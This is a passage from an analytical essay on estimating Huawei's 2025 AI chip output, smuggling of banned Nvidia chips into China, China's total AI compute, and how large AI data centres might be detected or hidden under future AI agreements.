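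On 2 December 2024 the American government announced controls on HBM, with full compliance due on 31 December. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. They count 11.4 million stacks sent to China by Samsung in all, and 13 million including other suppliers and routes.

The 7 million stacks alone give a simple estimate:

- 7,000,000 stacks ÷ 8 stacks per chip = 875,000 possible 910Cs.
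- 875,000 × 70 percent = about 612,000 finished 910Cs.

The 70 percent is an assumed packaging yield, the share of chips that still work after the maker has joined the logic dies and memory. A yield of 80 percent would give 700,000 chips, and 60 percent would give 525,000. Huawei could make more chips if it put some of the memory into 910Bs, since each 910B needs half as many stacks.

Epoch AI's calculation uses the whole stockpile of 13 million stacks and assumes that 80 percent, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025, which together contain 6.1 million stacks. With a packaging yield of 80 percent, Huawei would have used 7.6 million stacks to make them. This would leave 2.8 million for 2026, enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs.

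This calculation shows that Huawei had enough memory to make the estimated number of chips, but it cannot confirm the estimate because it uses that estimate as its starting point. The weakest assumption is that Huawei received 80 percent of the stacks, a figure Epoch AI bases on the company's share of Chinese AI computing power. Even if Huawei received only half of the 13 million stacks, it could have made about 650,000 910Cs with a packaging yield of 80 percent.

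If the official figure were Huawei's total output, the company would have left most of this memory in storage while its customers waited for chips. Making 200,000 910Cs would have required about 2 million stacks, less than a third of what Samsung shipped in one month. Memory also limited SemiAnalysis's forecast. The firm thought Huawei had access to enough logic dies for more than a million chips, although its report gives 1.175 million in one passage and almost 1.5 million in another.

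### What later evidence showed

Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in the Chinese market in 2025, according to IDC figures reported by Reuters in April 2026 and carried in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). Epoch AI later estimated 800,000, and its more detailed breakdown gives about 600,000 of the 910C and 200,000 of the 910B.

The *Wall Street Journal*'s report of more than 800,000 chips was the closest of the early figures and was published before Kessler testified. SemiAnalysis's estimate was equally close, but it came in September, when most of the year had passed. Bernstein's estimate was about 13 percent too low, and Nvidia's was about 25 percent too high. If the official figure referred to all the chips Huawei would complete, it was too low by a factor of four.

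These estimates may not be independent. Epoch AI relied on SemiAnalysis for the number of 910Cs because the firm's account was far more detailed than the others, and IDC's method is not public. IDC's figure for Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, can be compared with company accounts. IDC reported that Cambricon had shipped about 116,000 cards. Cambricon's annual report gives sales of 117,436 units, of which Epoch AI estimates that about 110,000 were data-centre AI chips. IDC was close, though it may have taken its number from Cambricon's accounts. Huawei publishes no such count, so IDC's figure for Huawei cannot be checked in the same way.

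Epoch AI's careful estimates can also be far off. In January 2026 it estimated, partly from satellite images of data centres, that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million of its Trainium2 AI chips. A month later, Amazon announced that it had deployed 1.4 million. If the estimate of Huawei's 2025 output were off by the same factor, the true number could be anywhere from 450,000 to 1.4 million, although IDC's figure makes the extremes less likely.

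Huawei's revenue provides another check. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, the company took in $7.5 billion from AI processors in 2025. For 200,000 chips, that is $37,500 each, far more than the roughly $25,000 Nvidia charged on average for its better Hopper chips. For 800,000, it is about $9,400 each, which looks low for a mix of mostly 910Cs. Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip designed for China, sold for $12,000 to $15,000 in early 2024, and a price of $15,000 would imply 500,000 chips. The revenue is evidence against the low official figure. It also raises some doubt about 800,000, though Huawei may have used many chips in its own cloud service or given large customers discounts.

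The total number of chips is better established than the mix of models. If Bloomberg's sources were right about 300,000 910Cs and IDC was right about the total, Huawei shipped about 500,000 910Bs. Epoch AI estimates that a 910C has about 0.77 times the processing power of an Nvidia H100, a standard American AI chip from 2022, and a 910B about 0.35 times. Epoch's own mix is equivalent to 530,000 H100s, while the mix implied by Bloomberg and IDC is equivalent to roughly 405,000, about a quarter less computing power from the same number of chips.

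In October 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights reported, based on a teardown of a few samples, that the 910C's key components came from TSMC and the two large Korean memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix. This is strong evidence that Huawei used foreign parts in its best chip, but a few samples cannot show what share of all 910Cs contained them.

### Who wanted a high or a low number

Nvidia presented its estimate while asking the Trump administration to let it sell advanced chips in China. It argued that if it stayed out of the market, Huawei's sales would rise sharply, and that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

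Nvidia's report contained no new modelling, even though Huawei is the company's main Chinese competitor. According to The Wire China, the report cited outside estimates from SemiAnalysis, CSIS, Bernstein, Morgan Stanley and others. Its figure of 1 million was therefore selected from public evidence and adds little to it. The report also treated the Taiwanese dies as a sign of Huawei's strength. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher on chips and AI policy, replied that Huawei would have had no reason to go to TSMC if it could make so many chips itself.

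Nvidia's figure was still closer to the retrospective estimates than the government's was. Its conclusion was less well supported than its count, because 1 million Huawei chips could not supply the world. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025, most of them much more powerful than Huawei's. McGuire calculated that even 800,000 910Cs would have had only about 5 percent of the total processing power of the chips Nvidia produced that year.

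McGuire, who helped design the chip controls as a national security official, had reason to show that Huawei was weak. He described 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, although the *Wall Street Journal* and SemiAnalysis had both published totals of about that size months before. The mistake did not affect his main argument, since Huawei remained far behind even when he assumed the higher number. SemiAnalysis also wants strict controls, but its estimate was high, which helped its case that Huawei was exploiting gaps in them.

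The US government's estimates of Huawei's output changed with the policy officials were defending. In June 2025, when Lutnick and Kessler were defending the export controls, they said Huawei could make at most 200,000 chips that year. In December, Bloomberg reported that officials approving H200 exports had relied on estimates that capacity for the 910C alone would reach "a few million" in 2026. John Moolenaar (2025), the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, quoted the report in a letter to Lutnick and asked for a briefing on the evidence. He thought it far from clear that China could make the 910C at scale without foreign parts.

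Officials did not publish an explanation of how capacity could have grown ten times or more in one year, though SMIC was expanding. Epoch AI's median forecast for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds, only 430,000 of them 910Cs. If that is roughly right, the June figure was too low as a guide to Huawei's supply and the December figure was too high.

Huawei's own statements are no more reliable. In June 2025 its chief executive told Chinese state media that the United States was exaggerating Huawei's progress on chips, a useful message for a company facing sanctions. By October 2026 Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, was telling customers that its Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China. According to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, he based this on Huawei's own estimate and gave no sales figures.

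### What secret collection could have settled

Most of the missing facts were secrets in Nye's sense, because someone at Huawei or SMIC knew them. Order books would have shown how many chips each customer had bought and received, and an agency with access to a buyer such as ByteDance could have checked them against the buyer's records. SMIC's records of yield and wafer allocation would have replaced the two guesses that make the foundry calculation range from 390,000 to 1.7 million. An inventory of dies and memory on 1 January 2025 would have given a good upper limit on that year's production in advance.

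Bloomberg's sources appear to have had something close to Huawei's production plan, since their figures included dies in storage and Huawei's internal estimates of yield. The plan implied about 300,000 910Cs for 2025, half of Epoch AI's estimate. If Epoch AI is right, an agency that stole the plan and trusted it would have made a worse forecast than an analyst who counted memory stacks.

Allied companies also had some of the most important evidence. TSMC had records of how many wafers it had made for Sophgo, and Samsung had records of how many memory stacks it had sold to Chinese customers. American investigators could request or demand these records, and the Commerce Department was already investigating TSMC. An intelligence agency would need spies or intercepts mainly to learn what happened after the parts reached China, such as how many Huawei received and how many were still in its warehouses.

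The public record does not show whether American agencies had all of this information in June 2025. If they did, Kessler's figure was either a narrow answer to Huizenga's question or a poor summary of what they knew. If they did not, they overlooked memory shipments that a private firm counted.

Smuggling is the hardest part to measure from public sources, and secret intelligence collection may matter more now that the stockpiles are running out. Epoch AI estimates smuggled memory from the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday. It counts unusually high sales as smuggled goods and divides them by an assumed price, a method it calls highly speculative. In July, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a senator's letter to Kessler quoting reports that a loophole in the foundry rules may be letting "an unknown number" of advanced chips reach Beijing.

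SemiAnalysis found the distributors' trade in company filings. It says it raised the matter privately in January 2025 and published its findings later, after which the distributors' revenue returned to normal. The firm believes this scheme has stopped but others may continue. A smuggler who has read its report would have good reason to avoid companies that publish monthly accounts, so an agency might need an informant or an intercepted message to find the next route.

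## Banned Nvidia chips and the data centres planned in Xinjiang

Smugglers bring finished AI chips into China as well as memory, and estimates of the number of chips vary widely. In July 2025 Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips to fulfil its AI ambitions* described plans for data centres in China's western deserts that would hold more than 115,000 Nvidia chips, which American law barred companies from selling to China without a licence. Bloomberg found the plans in investment approvals, tender documents and company filings, records similar to those CSET uses to study the Chinese military.

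### What the documents showed

In the last three months of 2024, local governments in Xinjiang, China's westernmost region, and neighbouring Qinghai approved 39 data centres, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. The companies behind them said in their investment plans that they intended to buy Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, which have the same peak speed, though the H200 has more memory. They did not explain how they would get the chips, and Washington had issued no licences for them. Chinese law does not forbid selling these chips inside China, which may be why the companies named them openly.

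Operators planned to put about 70 percent of the computing power of the 39 data centres in one compound in Yiwu, a county near the Gobi Desert. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* estimates that the compound would hold about 80,500 of the 115,000 chips. Servers with these chips usually hold eight each, so the 39 projects needed more than 14,000 servers, which would cost billions of dollars on the black market. Nyocor, an energy company, planned to install 625 servers and lease the first 250 to Infinigence AI, a company that sells computing power, according to The Decoder's *China's AI expansion in Xinjiang relies on Nvidia chips*.

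RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025) reports that by June 2025 at least seven projects were under construction or had won tenders for AI computing services. Bloomberg confirmed that builders were at work outside Yiwu. An employee of a large investor there said that DeepSeek and other start-ups had shown interest. Eight operators in Yiwu ignored the reporters' interview requests, refused them, or agreed and then cancelled.

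### What American officials said

Bloomberg also interviewed more than ten people with knowledge of the trade, including American investigators and participants in China's black market. Those familiar with the American investigations had not heard of the Xinjiang projects. They believed China had some banned chips, but they knew of no smuggling network that could buy more than 100,000 and deliver them to one place. Two former senior Biden administration officials thought there were about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips in China. One of them said that number would fill only one medium-sized data centre and was no cause for concern.

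Two former Biden administration officials believed there were 25,000 banned chips in China, but no agency endorsed the figure. The administration ended in January 2025, so their information may have been six months old. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked how many banned chips the Trump administration thought were in China.

The intelligence agencies may have known about Yiwu even though the investigators did not. People who build criminal cases against exporters follow particular shipments, and an agency with a classified report on a Chinese building site might not have shared it with them.

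Nvidia told Bloomberg that data centres built with smuggled chips made no business sense, partly because it would not support or repair the chips. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. A few weeks later Kessler, of the Commerce Department, told lawmakers that smuggling was happening. Nvidia had an interest in denying the smuggling, since proof of it could lead to tighter controls on its sales.

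### Why both figures could be right

The documents and the officials could both be right. An approval from late 2024 records what a company hoped to install in 2025 or later, while an investigator's tally covers chips that were already shipped and left evidence. China could have held 25,000 banned chips in July 2025 while operators in Xinjiang were still looking for 115,000 more.

Developers may also have inflated their plans, because promising a large project could win them cheap electricity, operating subsidies and other benefits from local authorities. Nvidia fairly pointed out that asking for restricted chips online is not the same as building a working data centre. Still, the investor in Yiwu planned to spend about 5 billion yuan (roughly $700 million) in 2025 and 2026. That is a lot to risk without expecting a supply of chips, although the buildings and power lines would serve Huawei's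 chips too.

The officials' number had a different weakness, because investigators count only the chips they find. A month before Bloomberg's report, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling probably undermined the controls significantly, and gave a central estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone. Its range was very wide, however, and the officials' 25,000 fell near the bottom of it.

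### Whether the chips arrived

Nobody has published proof that the Yiwu compound received large numbers of banned chips. In July 2025, Bloomberg found no evidence that China had gathered, or could gather, 115,000 of them. It also found no evidence that the smaller quantities already in China had gone to a few central sites.

In December 2025, Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips* reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers. H200s were clearly in use, but in small numbers. One professor in Beijing advertised that his laboratory had eight. Larger quantities were still only planned, including for two more projects in Xinjiang. A tender from Urumqi, the regional capital, asked for more than 8,000 H200s and 4,500 servers with Huawei's best chip. A project in Burqin county combined 1,000 servers using Chinese chips with 100 using H100s or H200s.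 Operators who planned for both Nvidia and Chinese chips could open with the Chinese ones if Nvidia's never arrived.

The following spring, *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, described hundreds of servers running in a 200-square-metre room in Hami, the city that administers Yiwu. A local official said that equipment had arrived but skilled staff had not. Xinhua did not name the chips, but it stressed that the region was deploying Chinese ones. If each server held eight chips, the room would hold a few thousand, a small part of the 80,500 planned for Yiwu, though it may be only one of many such rooms.

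Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that by October 2026 American officials believed China had smuggled in at least 115,000 Nvidia chips. This was far above the earlier figure of 25,000, but it was a total for the whole country and did not show where the chips were.

In November 2026 Bloomberg used public records to trace banned chips to a data centre outside Xinjiang, in Shanghai. Companies there had filed the records when they used servers as security for loans. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes how reporters entered a serial number from one filing into a public warranty database and found that it belonged to a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. Other filings listed 32 servers with H200s, and Engadget's *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies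 with smuggled NVIDIA chips* adds 52 with H100s or H200s and 22 with the H800, a version made for China that Washington later banned. At eight chips a server, these 106 servers hold about 850 chips. The filings cover only servers used as security for loans, and it is unclear whether every shipment lacked American approval.

A loan filing is much better evidence than a tender that chips have arrived, because a lender wants to know that the security exists. Analysts could look for similar filings from Yiwu, but they would also need purchase dates, because an H200 there today could be legal. After Trump decided in December 2025 to allow H200 exports, American chipmakers received approval to sell about 880,000 chips in China, including H200s and a rival chip from AMD, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

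### Estimates of smuggled chips

CNAS calculated its figure by multiplying the number of sellers on China's black market by the number of chips each sold. Neither number is known, so it used ranges, which for 2024 were roughly 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Values near the middle, such as 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, would give 120,000 chips. CNAS ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values from each range and records the spread of the results.

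Two later estimates covered smuggling up to the end of 2025. Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, used CNAS's number for 2024 and its own simulation for 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combined the black-market method with one that starts from known cases of diversion.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
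|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The later figures are higher partly because smugglers moved to Blackwell chips in 2025. ChinaTalk counts a B200, the main Blackwell model, as about 2.5 H100e.

Epoch AI's second method begins with about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or left legal supply chains. It then adjusts for false allegations, chips that never reached China and cases nobody detected. If half of the 282,000 H100e reached China and investigators had found a quarter of all smuggling, the true total would be 564,000 H100e. It would be 176,000 if they had found 80 percent, and 1.4 million if they had found a tenth. Nobody has measured the detection rate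 for chip smuggling, and Epoch AI bases its central guess of a quarter partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the 282,000 chips. One is the prosecution of people linked to the American server maker Super Micro. The other is an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's own checks located only about 86,000 of them, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. All the other cases total fewer than 30,000 chips, close to the former officials' figure of 25,000. The match may be chance, but one would expect it if the officials were relying on cases that investigators had already traced.

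The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both borrowed from CNAS. Customs data offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on the same mix of chips at the same prices as in the Super Micro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100e from Malaysia alone.

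Records that name individual chips reveal far less. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of Chinese government records. It found 56 chips worth $1.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. C4ADS acknowledged that its findings almost certainly understated the trade. Tom's Hardware also says $4.6 billion of Megaspeed's hardware went to China, but C4ADS gives that sum only as the value of the company's imports, and Nvidia had found most of the chips at Megaspeed's sites outside China.

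### How the criminal cases came to light

Prosecutions have become one of the best public sources on smuggling, because courts publish details that banks, shippers and suppliers normally keep private. The early cases were small. In February 2025 Singapore police arrested the chief executive of Aperia, a cloud company, who has pleaded not guilty to charges of defrauding server suppliers. Dell stopped selling to Aperia in the month of the arrest over fears of diversion. Bloomberg later matched the serial numbers of Aperia's servers to the 22 Dell machines in Shanghai, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*.

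American prosecutors traced payments from China in two smuggling cases late that year. In November they charged four people with sending hundreds of chips to China through a front company called Janford Realtor. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) describes wire transfers from China to the American sellers and false shipping papers. In December the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a $160 million scheme around a Texas company, Hao Global, which had received $50 million from China. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", according to PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation*. A plea agreement indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China, so this number is more reliable than most.

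The Super Micro case, which became public in 2026, was far larger. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Bangkok, which forwarded most of them to China. The conspirators allegedly used a hair dryer to peel serial-number stickers off real servers and put them on dummies to deceive inspectors. Officials released a surveillance video of this. The Commerce Department had stopped shipments to the Bangkok company long before the indictment. Officials also say Nvidia should have noticed that the company lacked the data-centre space to run what it was buying.

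The indictment alleges that $510 million worth of these servers reached China in April and May 2025. At the scheme's average price, that is about 16,000 chips. If the allegation is true, one group delivered almost two-thirds of the total the former officials gave for all of China in two months, shortly before Bloomberg published that total.

In August 2026 Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, in a case involving 74 servers with Blackwell chips. Prosecutors had their text messages, including one asking a driver to bring a forklift, according to *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a *New York Times* investigation published in The Business Times. In October American agents arrested a man accused of smuggling servers that held $300 million worth of AI chips.

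No prosecutor has publicly credited any of these cases to a spy or a foreign intercept, but an intelligence agency could have supplied the first tip, since prosecutors prefer evidence they can show in court. One finding in the Megaspeed affair could not have come from shipping records. The *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, the company's founder, had given information to Chinese intelligence officers. Beijing has denied the allegation.

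Politics may also have limited what investigators found. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that in 2025 Commerce Department staff had to get Kessler's approval before asking Nvidia about any case. Late that year the Justice Department asked the staff to pause their work on Megaspeed, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. The department says it enforces the rules strictly as written.

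### China's total computing power

Zakaria's smuggling figure is part of his larger estimate in ChinaTalk that China could use about 2.8 million H100e of AI compute in early 2026. He reached that total by adding up four sources.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
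| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Foreign cloud services | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

Legal imports are the most reliable part of the estimate, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. Huawei makes more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made total. Chinese companies also rent computers outside China through foreign cloud services, many of them in Southeast Asia. Zakaria estimated this part by combining known projects, such as a cluster ByteDance uses in Malaysia, with a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones.

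Adding up the four low figures and the four high ones gives almost exactly ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Adding them this way assumes that all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If their errors were independent, the 90 percent range would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

Another ChinaTalk writer, Nick Corvino, worked backwards from the computing that Chinese companies need to train and run their models. He also reached about 2.8 million H100e, and he and Zakaria compared results only after finishing. Even so, Zakaria was confident only that the total was right to within a factor of ten. Part of the uncertainty comes from using H100e as the unit, because it measures peak speed. China legally bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e although they run finished models well.

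### What settling the question would change

Secret intelligence that settled the Xinjiang dispute would hardly change the estimate of China's computing power. The gap between 115,000 and 25,000 is 90,000 chips, or 90,000 H100e, since an H100 and an H200 count the same. That is about 3 percent of the estimated total of 2.8 million H100e, or 5 percent if the true total is 1.8 million and 2 percent if it is 4.8 million. If the 25,000 chips were elsewhere and Xinjiang also received its full 115,000, the addition would still be only about 4 percent of the 2.8 million.

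Settling the whole smuggling question would help more. If an agency proved that smugglers had brought in exactly 452,000 H100e, and the other three parts of the estimate stayed as uncertain as before, the range would shrink from 1.8–4.8 million to 2.0–3.9 million, using ChinaTalk's method of adding up the low figures and the high figures separately. If the proven number were Epoch AI's 660,000 instead, the central estimate would rise by about 7 percent, to 3.05 million.

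Knowing foreign cloud use exactly would narrow the range by about as much. The American government may not need spies to learn it, because sellers of computing time know who pays them, whereas smugglers try to hide the buyer from everyone along the route. In November 2026 the government began requiring some overseas data centres to identify their end users.

The 90,000 chips would matter more if one developer had them in one place. The American company xAI used about 100,000 H100s to train Grok 3, one of the most advanced models of 2025. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips for its R1 model, but 30,000 of these were H20s, so the total was equivalent to about 25,000 H100s. A single cluster of 90,000 would have had more than three times as much computing power. Spread over 39 sites, the same chips could serve many customers but would be much harder to use for one large training run.

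Useful secret intelligence would therefore have been about Yiwu itself. Analysts could not tell an Nvidia server from a Huawei one in satellite pictures, but an operator's order to a broker, a delivery list or an engineer's account of the server halls could have shown whether the chips had arrived, whether they worked together and who was using them. With such evidence, American officials could have traced the serial numbers back to the exporters if the chips had been delivered, or focused on Malaysia and Thailand if the halls were empty.

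The answer would have been most useful in July 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that by late 2026 Huawei was running 81,000 H100 equivalents at one site in Inner Mongolia, and its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts another site in the region at 123,000. The US government had also approved the sale to China of almost ten times as many chips as were in dispute.

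## Whether a large AI data centre could be hidden

Bloomberg found the plans for Yiwu because developers had named the banned chips in public documents. A government hiding a data centre would not publish such documents, and it might disguise the building. Outsiders would have to detect the site's electricity use, heat or construction, or find somebody who knew about it. Hidden data centres would matter most if governments agreed to limit AI development, since each would worry that another was training models at an undeclared site. Several groups of researchers have therefore studied how a state could hide a large AI data centre and how other states might find it.

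### What outsiders can already find

In November 2025 Epoch AI launched a free database of the largest American AI data centres, and it has since added sites in other countries. According to its *Methodology*, staff usually first hear of a site from a news report, company announcement, social media post or another database. They then study satellite images, some ordered from commercial operators, and search for permits. Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units on the roof or around the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby.

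For example, Epoch AI read in the press that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. Staff searched images of the county and found a large area of newly cleared land. The buildings on it looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana, so staff recognised them.

The outside of a building also gives a rough idea of how much computing goes on inside, because the cooling equipment must be able to remove the heat from the chips. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its size and its fans, multiplies by the number of units, and allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The flow of cooling water listed in a permit implied almost the same figure.

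Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its figures for the power of a site's computers to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its staff first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Permits provide a check on estimates of a site's power demand. American data centres normally need an air-pollution permit that lists their backup diesel generators, whose total capacity often matches the site's peak demand. But the largest sites increasingly have much less backup power than that, and companies can change their plans after filing them. For the OpenAI and Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources, whose figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

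On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. The September estimate was 44 percent, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Most of the missing capacity is probably not secret, because Epoch AI generally looks for the biggest sites first and leaves out most sites that opened before 2024. It also acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant share. Some large sites are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard data centre, for example, can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

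Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, and China is harder to cover. Outside the United States, permits are often unavailable online, and without them Epoch AI knows much less about what a company will build next. Chinese substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings, although the cables coming out are still visible. Beijing also limits foreign access to Chinese data.

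Even so, Epoch AI used satellite images, company disclosures and its cooling model to estimate that the computers at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia have a capacity of 170 MW. This is good evidence that outsiders can measure a Chinese site once they know where it is, but much weaker evidence that they could find one whose owner was trying to hide it.

Satellites can observe a data centre without the cooperation of anyone in the country below. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which builds on Epoch AI's work, recommends them as one of several ways to monitor future AI agreements. However, images cannot show who is using the computers, and Epoch AI often cannot find out because AI companies keep many of their deals with cloud providers secret.

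### The physical signs of 100,000 chips

Research on hidden sites often uses 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips as its example. Scher and Thiergart (2024) calculate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that these chips and their servers would draw about 130 MW. Epoch AI's method adds 14 percent for networking and other computer equipment, then 20 to 40 percent for cooling and electrical losses at peak. The whole site would therefore need about 180 to 210 MW.

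A site with Huawei's chips would be easier to notice because it would need about 40 percent more electricity than one with H100s for the same computing power. Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger work out at about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for the computers alone, compared with about 1.5 for real H100s.

A supply of this size requires a large grid connection or a power station on the site. If the site uses the grid, the electricity company will see a load that hardly changes between day and night, whereas demand from most commercial buildings rises and falls. This narrows the search but doesn't identify an AI site, because smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that American officials have identified 137 such mines, some drawing as much as 500 MW.

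The site must also release its heat, and infrared satellite images may show whether the cooling equipment is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre might stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day because its chips run constantly. But they doubt that satellites can distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind, and more than 80 percent of the electricity data centres used in 2024 was for work other than AI.

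Construction gives analysts more time to notice a site. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI. During that time, the European satellite Sentinel-2 takes frequent, free images sharp enough to show land clearing and new buildings. Analysts can then buy sharper images of places that interest them.

The site's owner must also buy a great deal of equipment. Epoch AI assumes a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computer power, which comes to about $5.6 billion for 100,000 H100s. About $3.8 billion of this would go on servers and networking. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for such purchases in financial records.

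Analysts can trace the chips themselves to some extent. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to a particular company. They think further work could identify the owners of many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That is ten times as many as the example site needs, so counting chips cannot rule it out.

All these signs fade as a site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

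| Chips (H100e) | Power | Typical cooling | Similar-looking places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Other data centres, large factories |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Millions of businesses |

The smallest of these fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 MW. They cite a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. They acknowledge that the limit rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

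### Ways to hide a data centre

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, think the easiest way to hide a large data centre is to make it look like an ordinary industrial building. The equipment can arrive in normal deliveries, and workers coming and going would not seem unusual.

The cooling could still give the building away. A 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres and would normally need cooling towers or large chillers. Cooling towers serve 43 percent of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres, but only 3 percent of smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A careful builder would put the chips in a much bigger building than they needed, or in a factory that already used a lot of power and cooling. Observers might still notice if the factory did not operate normally,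 for example if a paper mill took no deliveries of wood or pulp.

A state could also put the chips in a mine or dig a cavity for them, and pass off the construction as mining. Technicians could still walk in and repair the machines. Sensors that detect underground construction exist, but Scher and Thiergart note that these sensors may be unable to tell a data centre from any other tunnel. An underground site would have to release as much heat as a surface site of the same size, through vents or running water, so the best places would be near other industry or a large river.

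Generating electricity on site would keep a data centre's power use out of the grid's records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this fairly easy at any size, and it may attract less attention if more commercial data centres do the same. Scher and Thiergart point out that reactors on some American aircraft carriers can supply up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a state with a nuclear navy could probably power a covert site. But a private power station also leaves evidence. Gas turbines need a pipeline or fuel deliveries and show up in satellite images. A reactor has to get rid of more heat than the chips it powers.

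Underwater sites have attracted attention because the sea hides the building and cools the chips. Microsoft sank a capsule with 864 servers off Orkney in Scotland from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1 percent of them failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land. The Chinese company Highlander now runs commercial capsules off the island of Hainan. Teague and colleagues believe it would be feasible to power and cool 100,000 H100s on the seabed.

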